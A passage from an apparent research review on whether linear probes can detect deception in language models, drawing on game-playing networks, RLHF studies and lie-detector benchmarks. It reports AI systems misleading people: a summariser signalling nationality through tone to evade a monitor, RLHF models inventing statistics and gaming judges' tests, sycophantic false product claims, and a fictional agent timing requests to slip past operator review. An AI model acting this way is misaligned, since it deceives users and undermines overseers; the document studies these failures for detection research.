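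Bush and colleagues then built puzzles with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They added the probe's direction for "never" at the squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the agent walk the long way 98.8% of the time and push a box the long way 80.6% of the time. Adding random directions instead worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

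A plan, like a function vector, resembles Anscombe's shopping list, so a probe fitted to true and false statements might miss it. Bush and colleagues could read the plan because they labelled the agent's activations with its later actions.

### Many narrow rules in place of a general one

The rule for a legal Othello move is short, and a programmer would write it once and apply it to every square. The network can't easily do this. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating its board move by move would take about 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game, and the network has eight.

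Researchers who examined its neurons in 2024 found many local rules instead. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the record. Other neurons each detect a few arrangements of discs that make one specific move legal. Neurons in just three layers detect about three quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't rule out a general algorithm working alongside these rules, but their best guess was that there isn't one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) has since used decision trees to automate the search for such rules.

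Language models seem to do arithmetic in a similar way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, completing prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron is highly active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely as the next token.

Suppose two more neurons respond to this prompt, one favouring answers that end in 8 and the other favouring answers from 140 to 165. Each needs only a rough feature of the two numbers, such as their last digits or approximate sizes. 158 is the only number that all three neurons favour, so the model answers 158. None of the neurons carries out the subtraction, and no part of the model has to contain the method of columns and borrowing that children learn. Because the neurons respond to patterns and not to particular sums, the same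 ones can help with many subtractions that never appeared in training.

The experiments support this account. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of these neurons to a recognisable type of heuristic, such as one for a range of answers. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums to which that heuristic applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other sums. The model still got most of the affected sums right because other heuristics also favoured the right answer. Another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, got almost every sum wrong when the researchers disabled 25 neurons per layer chosen from all the heuristics that applied to that sum.

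Heuristics also explain some of the mistakes. Llama3-8B had enough relevant neurons for the sums it got wrong, but together those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. A model using the schoolbook method correctly wouldn't fail in this way.

However, the researchers defined the types of heuristic by eye and may have missed a more general pattern. The models they studied also read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit. They also had to answer immediately. A model that writes out its working could follow the schoolbook method in its text, however it computes each step internally.

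This is some of the best evidence for premise 2, because it comes from language models and concerns a skill whose rules everyone knows. But the models did encode propositions. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 encodes something that can be true or false, and a linear probe could read the final answer from layer 16 onwards. The researchers didn't find anything that stands for the method. A general rule for subtraction would also fail Davies's test, since no single structure causes all the correct answers, though each narrow heuristic might pass the test for its own small pattern.

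### Why a rule is hard to probe for

To fit a probe, researchers need examples with different labels. The state and the plan change from one position to the next, but the rules of Othello are the same in every game. For a probe of "a move must trap at least one disc", every position would have the label "true", so the probe could succeed by always giving the same answer. If researchers fail to find such a proposition with a probe, that is therefore very weak evidence that it is absent from the network.

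One remedy is to vary the rules, as *MetaOthello* (2026) does by training some networks on several variants of Othello at once. Linear probes can read the board in every variant. Researchers could also train a probe to identify which variant is being played, but its success would show only that the network distinguishes the variants. The network could do this with something like a label that switches between sets of narrow heuristics, without representing what the rules of any variant require.

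Researchers can sometimes recognise a rule in a network's structure instead. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* suggests that a network's knowledge of how a knight moves might consist of a collection of circuits and heuristics, with no feature for the rule. Jenner and colleagues found something like this in Leela's network. In 22 of its 360 attention heads, information flows mainly between squares a knight's move apart, and in another 56 it flows mainly between squares a bishop's or rook's move apart.

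These heads affect the network's play. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's square, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Engineers had supplied part of the rule by listing, in each square's input, the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The heads sort these squares by type of piece. They apply the knight's move but contain no statement of it, so a truth probe would have nothing to classify. A researcher can still see that they apply it by tracking where the information goes.

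### Chess strategies that grandmasters could learn

Unlike the rules of a game, a strategy suits some positions and not others, so researchers can compare positions where it applies with positions where it doesn't. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for strategies that humans don't yet know, so nobody could supply labels.

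They started from AlphaZero's own search, which compares possible continuations of a game. For each position, they took the continuation it preferred and some that it judged to be worse. They then looked for a direction v in the activations such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations on the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those on a worse one. Many directions can satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most of the entries zero.

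A direction found in this way might mean nothing. Schut and colleagues checked each direction by using it to select example positions, then testing whether a second network trained on those positions got better at similar ones. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), this test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers also removed directions that patterns in human games could explain.

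Schut and colleagues then gave four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, puzzles based on the remaining directions. The players tried some puzzles, saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four improved. The researchers call the study preliminary, and with so few players it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice.

In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks seem ready to attack the black king, and most players would attack. AlphaZero moves the queen back and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify. The grandmasters learned it from examples, much as the boxer shows his method by re-enacting it. A strategy can have a direction in activation space even when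 nobody can express it well in a sentence. This is a reason to read strategies from activations, but not with a probe that needs statements labelled true or false.

The method can't show how much of AlphaZero's strategy is readable, because it looks only for linear directions and discards most of those it finds. Human concepts may also be easier to read from some layers than from others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-level chess transformer. Probes for concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones, which are closer to the choice of a move.

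### From a board to a reader's beliefs

These results favour the less ambitious form of the challenge, in which a misleading model encodes the facts it uses but not propositions about its method. The Othello network needs the state of the board to find legal moves, and it came to encode that state without being explicitly trained to. For a chatbot that misleads customers, the corresponding facts include what each customer believes, what she has already asked and what would make her suspicious. If the chatbot's replies depend on these facts, it probably encodes at least some of them.

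The comparison is limited because researchers can't work out a customer's beliefs from her messages the way they can work out an Othello board from the list of moves. If a probe's reading differs from the true board, either the probe or the network is wrong. But researchers would have to guess the customer's beliefs or ask her, and a probe that disagreed with their label might still be reading the model's opinion of her beliefs correctly.

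They might also choose the wrong labels, as Li and colleagues did with black and white. Suppose the chatbot encodes whether the customer agrees with it and whether it has called the fees low or high. Her belief about the fees is then an exclusive-or of the two, so a linear probe for it could fail even though the model has the information to work it out. The chatbot might also rely on shortcuts, as the Othello network seems to do late in the game. For instance, the chatbot could change the subject whenever a message sounds irritated, without representing what the customer believes.

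It is less certain that language models plan as Leela's network does. Jenner and colleagues say that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models, and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. A chatbot that chose each reply afresh could mislead without planning beyond that reply.

The plan would still be more useful than the state for detecting deception, since an honest model may encode the same facts about its customers as a deceptive one. Researchers could adapt the Sokoban experiment by labelling each point in a conversation with what the chatbot does later, such as whether it mentions the fees. If a probe predicted this better than a classifier given only the text, they could push the activations in the opposite direction and see whether the chatbot brought up the fees. They wouldn't need to know why changing the subject works on customers, or whether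 the chatbot represents the reason.

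## Can a model mislead people by skill alone?

The Othello network makes legal moves, but researchers have found no general rule for legal moves inside it. Premise 3 of the challenge to belief probes is that misleading people may be a skill of this kind. That depends on what a speaker has to believe to mislead someone, which varies greatly between forms of deception.

### What a deceiver has to believe

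Smith and colleagues distinguish three levels of deception, adapting a scheme that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. The lowest is passive deception, as when a stick insect fools predators because it looks like a twig. The insect can't stop looking like one, and it needs no beliefs about twigs or predators.

In conditioned deception, a cue triggers the misleading behaviour. For example, a dog whines at the door, its owner wrongly assumes that it needs the toilet, and it plays in the garden once it is let out. The dog may have learned only that whining at the door gets it into the garden. It has to notice the door, but it needs no belief about what its owner thinks. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably belongs in the same category, because it has to register the name but isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

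Tactical deception, such as a bluff in poker, depends on beliefs about another person's beliefs. The player believes that her hand is weak and that her opponent will take a large bet as a sign of a strong hand and fold. If she expected him to call, she wouldn't bluff. Smith and colleagues call only this level strategic deception.

The stick insect and the dog show that a creature can mislead others with few beliefs or none, but neither has much skill. A dog that went on whining at an openly sceptical owner would have only a habit by Ryle's standard, since it wouldn't be correcting its mistakes. Premise 3 requires an example of something that adapts nearly as well as the poker player but has beliefs as modest as the dog's.

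### A loan summary that gets past a monitor

It can be hard to tell which level a trained model has reached. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided whether to grant the loan. The experimenters had biased the data so that training rewarded decisions in favour of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that explicitly mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which conveyed the information to the second copy without triggering the monitor's penalty.

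The model may have planned this, in which case it would represent that the monitor looks for mentions of nationality, that the second copy still needs to know the nationality, and that a critical tone will convey it. Or training may have strengthened critical wording for some nationalities just because that wording raised the reward. Smith and colleagues expect the second explanation is right because the task is so narrow, but they say it would take further investigation to find out.

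A probe for nationality should work in either case, since the model's wording depends on nationality, but only the planner has to represent the monitor. Smith and colleagues also expect different low-level deceptive behaviours to rely on different mechanisms, so a detector that caught every planner might still miss this model.

### How approval can favour a false answer

A reflex like this can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on its customers' approval. When customers ask a certain type of question, the chatbot can give a true answer, which they approve of 55% of the time, or a confident false one, which they approve of 70% of the time. The chatbot's policy, its rule for choosing between the two, contains one adjustable number θ. It gives the false answer with probability

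p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),

so its expected approval is

0.55(1 − p) + 0.70p = 0.55 + 0.15p.

Training changes θ to raise expected approval. The slope with respect to θ is 0.15p(1 − p), which is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so every step makes the false answer more likely. If the chatbot starts out giving the false answer 10% of the time, and each step adds ten times the slope to θ, the first step raises p to 11.3%. After 18 steps, p is just over 90%, and expected approval has risen from 56.5% to 68.6%.

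The calculation uses only the two approval rates. The policy has no variable for whether an answer is true or for what the customer will believe. If the false answer had been true and customers had reacted the same way, every training step would have been identical.

This policy has only one number and two answers, so it is a habit rather than a skill. A more capable version would need more variables. For example, customers can easily check opening hours, so they might approve of a false answer about them only 20% of the time. Training would then favour true answers about opening hours and false ones about, say, long-term returns. The policy would have to distinguish between subjects, and a large model trained on many subjects might learn to encode how easily customers can check a claim. It would also have to encode the true opening hours to state them.

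The example assumes that people approve of confident false answers more often than true ones. If people approved of true answers more often, the same training would make the chatbot more honest.

### Models that became more convincing but not more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval has this effect on real judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Usually, people judge a sample of outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores more highly.

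The study used two tasks. In the first, Llama-2-7B answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. It chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. One version of the model was trained with a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to people's general preferences between chatbots' replies.

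In the second task, a programming model wrote solutions to problems from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its problem's tests, and problems had 34 tests on average. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. The checkers typically wrote two or three simple tests. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

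Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. For each task, they judged both models' outputs on 250 questions or problems.

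Correctness barely changed, but the judges' approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. The judges also made more mistakes. The last column of the table shows how often they approved a wrong output, counting only cases that both models got wrong.

| Task and reward | Judges' errors, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
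| QuALITY, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. Between 71% and 90% of the judges did worse, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible judges can't explain the rise. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since the readers used their full three minutes for both models and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the model after RLHF.

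Both models invented evidence, but it was more persuasive after RLHF. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The model also argued more consistently after RLHF, whereas before it had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branches, so the judges had to rely on tests. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the collection's own tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the collection's tests, but its mistake was easy to find because the code was clearly organised. The model had never seen the judges' tests, so its ability to pass tests generalised at least a little beyond its training.

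Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded for being correct. These models became more accurate, and the judges' false-positive rate rose much less. This supports their explanation that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the models could have known

A model that argues well for a wrong answer may be ignoring what it believes, or it may be mistaken. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) gives reason to reinterpret the QuALITY result. The researchers examined the code and found that it had cut each passage to a few hundred tokens during training. GPT-4o judged the shortened passages insufficient to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward correct answers only by chance. When Chandna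 and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the new model and prompts with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real judges often can't check a long text. But they don't mention these limits in their paper, where they present the training as a standard procedure.

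Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human judges, so the corrected model may still be unusually convincing when it is wrong. But their result makes it unlikely that the original model was ignoring a belief about the right answer, since it usually had no way to form one. Its choices were guesses, and training improved its arguments for them. This is fairly close to skill without belief, at least about the answer. The model may still have encoded that a quotation it was about to invent wasn't in the text it had seen.

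Plain error seems a better explanation of the APPS result. The training rewarded programs that pass easy tests, and the model got better at writing them. If it had no view on whether they would pass harder tests, it wasn't hiding anything. Chandna and colleagues also found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the judges.

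### Why the probe's failure proves little

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe. They started from a method that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had used in 2024 on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The method needs only two examples. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. The probe's direction is the difference between the model's activations on the two examples.

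Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by training a one-layer neural network on the activations and testing various layers and training settings. Even the best version did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF, whereas MacDiarmid's probe had detected the sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993.

This looks like what premise 2 predicts, but there are simpler explanations. If the programs were plain errors, the model may have had no internal state that marked them as wrong, and a probe for deception would correctly have found nothing. Or the model may have encoded that a program was likely to fail, but in a direction unrelated to whether an assistant says it is helpful. The sleeper agent is also an easy case, because it has to register its trigger to respond to it, and a probe may detect that. A better test would fit a probe to correct and incorrect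 programs from the same model before RLHF and see whether it still worked afterwards. Wen and colleagues' result does support their narrower conclusion that a detector's success on deliberately trained deception doesn't show it will work on unintended deception.

### Claims that stop following beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studies a case in which the model had the relevant facts. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for statements made without caring whether they are true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid stating it, a bullshitter can ignore it.

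Their Bullshit Index measures how little a model's claims depend on its beliefs. They ask the model about a statement in a multiple-choice question and take the probability it gives to "true" as its belief p. They then record whether it claims in its reply that the statement is true. The index is

1 − |r|, where r = (m₁ − m₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here m₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, m₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

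Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it says the first two are true and the others are false, r is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it says the opposite about all four, r is −0.95, but the index is still 0.05, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as much as an honest speaker's do. If it says only the first and last are true, r is 0 and the index is 1.

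In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues had an AI assistant help customers who wanted a product with a certain feature. They told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or didn't tell it either way. They compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, and used another language model to classify the assistant's claims. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

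| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

When a product lacked the feature, the model seems to have ignored a belief it held. The information was in its prompt, and before RLHF it had seldom made the false claim. A belief probe might do well in this case, because the claim contradicts information that the model probably encodes. When the model didn't know whether a product had the feature, it had no belief to ignore. It had learned to say what customers like to hear, as the chatbot in the approval example would.

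However, a model that claims nearly everything is true can have a high index even if its beliefs fully determine its claims. For example, if a model's beliefs in 20 statements are evenly spaced and it claims that all but the one it finds least likely are true, its index is about 0.62. Some of the rise after RLHF may therefore reflect a lower standard for making a claim rather than indifference to the truth. The belief measure also comes from the model's behaviour, not its activations, and Smith and colleagues warn that a belief a model expresses in one context may not be the one it has in another.

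Some of the assistant's replies were misleading without being false, which Liang and colleagues call paltering. Mary's reply about Valentino's illness is an example. An AI assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. In the shopping experiment, paltering increased by 57.8% after RLHF, and the average harm it did to customers' choices nearly doubled. The exact increase is uncertain because people often disagreed about which replies contained tactics of this kind, but the harm to customers' choices is more objective evidence that the replies were misleading. It isn't clear whether the assistant represented that its replies would mislead.

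### Deception built from harmless steps

Approval training can produce misleading behaviour gradually. In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described how an AI system might instead become deceptive suddenly, by combining abilities that are harmless on their own. He calls this problem deep deceptiveness and illustrates it with a story he admits is fanciful.

An AI system designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a human-run laboratory. Its developers have trained it so that an internal mechanism shuts down any thought about deceiving them. The system notices that long instructions cause delays. This happens because the operators review them, but the system can't think about that, because the mechanism also blocks thoughts about avoiding review. It can still look for patterns, and it finds that the delays depend on how long and how unusual the instructions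 are and on which operators seem to be working.

When its thinking on the subject keeps stalling, the system turns to a method that has helped with other hard problems and represents the situation as an abstract graph, with points for the operators and weights for how carefully each tends to check. It searches the graph and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long request after a dozen short ones. The blocking mechanism does not respond during this process because nobody trained it on graphs.

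A system that couldn't look for patterns or restate a problem would be much less capable. Soares argues that deceiving the operators would in fact help the system reach its goal. This is a fact about the world rather than a feature of any one thought, so a system that is good at finding and exploiting useful facts may exploit this one too.

One commenter objected that the system in the story applies all its intelligence to biology and none to being honest. If it also aimed to be honest, it would look for ways its plans might mislead people as thoroughly as it looks for ways to save time. Another suggested that the developers could train it to reject deceptive plans, however it restated them, as well as plans for getting around this restriction. A third argued that deception is a relation between a system and the people it deals with, so the system could treat a deceived operator as a bad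 outcome and avoid it through ordinary planning. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center thought the system's problem was that it failed to understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares replied that it is harder to make a system care about reporting its reasoning than to make it understand that reasoning.

The first and third objections describe ways to prevent the deception, but both ways require the system to represent whether its plans will mislead anyone. An honest system may therefore need this representation more than a deceptive one does. If the developers prevented the deception in either way, there would be a representation for a probe to find, and its absence could be a warning sign.

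The story supports premise 3 only in part. The system never represents that it will deceive the operators, much as the chess program never represents that it is making a discovered attack. But its graph encodes who checks carefully, which is a fact about the people it misleads. A probe fitted to ordinary text might miss this fact because the graph stores it in an unusual format. The story is also only an argument about what could happen, and nobody has observed a model deceiving people in this way.

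### Is pure skill a problem for lie detectors?

A defender of belief probes can accept that some models mislead people by skill alone but deny that this matters. Smith and colleagues say that a strategic deceiver must be able to say things it knows to be false, so a detector for such statements could expose it. A model that has no view on whether its claims are true isn't lying, so a lie detector that finds nothing in it hasn't made a mistake. They also think that developers can deal with lower levels of deception by other means. Sycophancy, for example, shows up in ordinary behavioural tests, and further training can reduce it. A strategic deceiver might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, but a model that misleads by skill alone would have no such plan.

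The first part is right about lying but not about deception in general, since Mary misleads John without saying anything false. To address this, Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model further questions and checking those answers for knowing falsehoods. If John asked Mary whether she had seen Valentino last night, she would have to admit it, lie or evade again. This works on Mary because she knows about the date. But the shopping assistant that knew nothing about a product could insist that the product had the feature, and a lie detector might still find no statement that the assistant knew to be false. The detector would be correct, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from its result that customers could trust the assistant.

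The second part is more persuasive for narrow skills. If a chatbot misleads customers only about fees, a tester who knows the fees can soon find out. But suppose it learned from customers' approval of its advice on thousands of products, and now gives convincing bad advice about products that weren't in its training. The obvious behavioural test is to have people read its advice and judge it. Wen and colleagues ran such a test with experienced judges, paid to be right. After RLHF, the judges approved of about two thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers discovered this only because they already had the correct answers, which groups of three to five people had established without a time limit. They add that developers who spot-check their own model could make the same mistake.

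A system can also pass a test without knowing it is being tested. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and evolved. To stop them from copying themselves faster and faster, he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and to stop copying themselves until they had left it. When he made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up at random, so some got through. These behaviours evolved because Ofria deleted the organisms that failed his test, not because the organisms had any thoughts about him or the test.

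Developers could make the same mistake if they kept retraining a chatbot until it passed a particular test. Ofria eventually solved his problem by monitoring the organisms constantly and removing any that sped up. Similarly, a bank could check what customers believe or choose after real conversations, as Liang and colleagues did when they measured the harm to shoppers' decisions. This would catch paltering as well as false claims, but only where the bank can establish what the customers should have believed.

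A skill that generalises this widely can't consist of separate reflexes, so the chatbot would have to encode facts about its customers, as an honest adviser would. Whether it also encodes which of its claims are false depends on its training. If customers often caught its mistakes, it would win more approval by keeping track of what is true, at least on the subjects they can check, and a probe might then find that information. It would gain little by keeping track if customers could rarely tell its true claims from its false ones. Misleading people by skill alone is therefore most plausible on subjects where people can't check what a model says, which is also where behavioural tests are weakest.

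## How well do probes catch deception?

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report some of the best results in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They fitted linear probes to Meta's chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using pairs of conversations in which the model gives the same factual reply but is told to pretend to be an honest person in one and a deceptive person in the other. The probe isn't given the last few tokens of the reply, so its input might be "The blue whale is the" without the end of the sentence. It therefore learns to recognise when the model has been told to deceive, rather than when a statement is false.

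Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on a chatbot playing a dishonest car salesman, a trading agent that hides its use of an insider tip, and a model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. They call these results promising but not good enough for a robust defence, and note that the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception when nobody is deceiving anyone.

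Even a probe this accurate would raise many false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100,000 replies are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of them and flags 1% of the rest will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

Cooney and colleagues found that the catch rate was also partly due to a mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens although the method scores whole replies. When they corrected this, the catch rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports reproducing the original results, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce them only by copying the mistake.

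In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed transcripts that a different model, Gemini, had written. This result shows that a model's activations can reflect signs of falsification in a text it reads, but it doesn't show what Gemini believed when it wrote the transcripts.

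### Instructed and role-played falsehoods

In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues instructed models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Probes did no better than chance at telling the two apart in models with 1.5 billion weights. They were 70% to 80% accurate on models with at least 7 billion, and over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason. When the researchers removed the direction a probe had found and fitted a new probe, it often worked too. They found about 20 such directions in a small model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. Boxo and colleagues doubt that arguing for an assigned wrong answer is true deception.

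A probe can also detect the instruction instead of the falsehood. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* had models answer questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters who deny established facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes distinguished these answers from a normal assistant's, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But a probe could separate the two sets of answers by the prompt alone. When the researchers placed true and false answers after the same character's prompt, the AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-trained probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of Cooney's probe, which reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

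One reason seems to be that the probes had learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions. In another test, the model had to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with the wrong answer "[11]". On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more honest. The exception ranked answers in reverse on some other tests.

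The researchers then fitted a new linear probe to simple facts, including examples in which the prompt demanded a wrong answer. It had an AUROC of 0.976 at separating true from false answers given under the same character prompt. The researchers designed both the probe and the tests, and they expect other misleading correlations remain. Still, the result indicates that the model encoded the truth linearly while playing the character, and that many earlier probes missed it because of their training data.

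### Does a triggered model deceive?

MacDiarmid and colleagues' sleeper agent writes flawed programs when the prompt gives the year as 2024, but not when it gives 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe detected these programs even though neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in the examples used to fit it. A probe made by the same method had an AUROC of only 0.549 on the role-played falsehoods in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, and 0.325 when both answers shared a prompt.

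Smith and colleagues question whether a triggered model is deceiving anyone or just has a conditioned reflex. The model might represent its answer as false, or it might have learned in training that the trigger changes which answer is right.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to separate these possibilities by comparing two versions of GPT-2, a small early language model. One gave correct answers normally and wrong ones after a trigger. The other had learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma measured how spread out the activations were with the quantity

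residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈)/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …),

where the σs measure the strength of the activations along their main directions, from strongest to weakest. The residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher in the triggered model, although both gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma takes this as a sign that the triggered model's answer conflicts with what it knows.

But the trigger also makes the prompt longer, and that alone could raise the residual rank. A text of eight tokens or fewer has at most eight such directions, so its residual rank is zero, and each further token can add another direction. Nyoma matched the lengths in an experiment with instructed lies, and the difference shrank but didn't disappear. The comparison for the triggered model lacks this control, so it is weak evidence that the model knew its answers were false.

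### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

In 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies by four open-weight models. Like the MASK benchmark, it defines a model's belief as what the model consistently says when it isn't pressured to lie. Its seven datasets include cases of insider trading, direct instructions to lie, and models fine-tuned to hide what they know about a user.

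*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions had balanced accuracy close to chance on most of these datasets, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors often fail to generalize from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

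In the hardest dataset, the model is asked about dangerous topics and claims not to know answers it has shown it knows. On Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, far below chance. A similar probe at a middle layer ranked the replies well but flagged none of the lies at the chosen threshold.

A probe fitted to the benchmark's own examples did detect these lies, but it may have detected only their wording. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge. A detector that checked whether a reply denied knowledge would have an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

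Al Zami and colleagues looked at replies that all read "I do not know the answer." Of Llama's replies, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Directions based on role-played honest and deceptive characters did no better than random directions at telling the two apart.

A direction for knowledge worked better. It was the difference between the model's average activations on 60 questions it could answer and on 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The same denial followed every question. This direction separated the lies from the identical honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

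The direction might partly reflect the type of question, since a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. But the result suggests that a probe can sometimes detect a fact that the prompt doesn't contain, in this case that the model knows the answer. That doesn't make the method a reliable lie detector. At thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, all six detectors compared caught less than half of the lies on every model.

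### Why a probe fails on a new kind of deception

Narrow training data could explain many of these failures, even if no propositions are missing. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the original honest-or-deceptive instructions on Gemma 2 9B and found that the AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about software problems in the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

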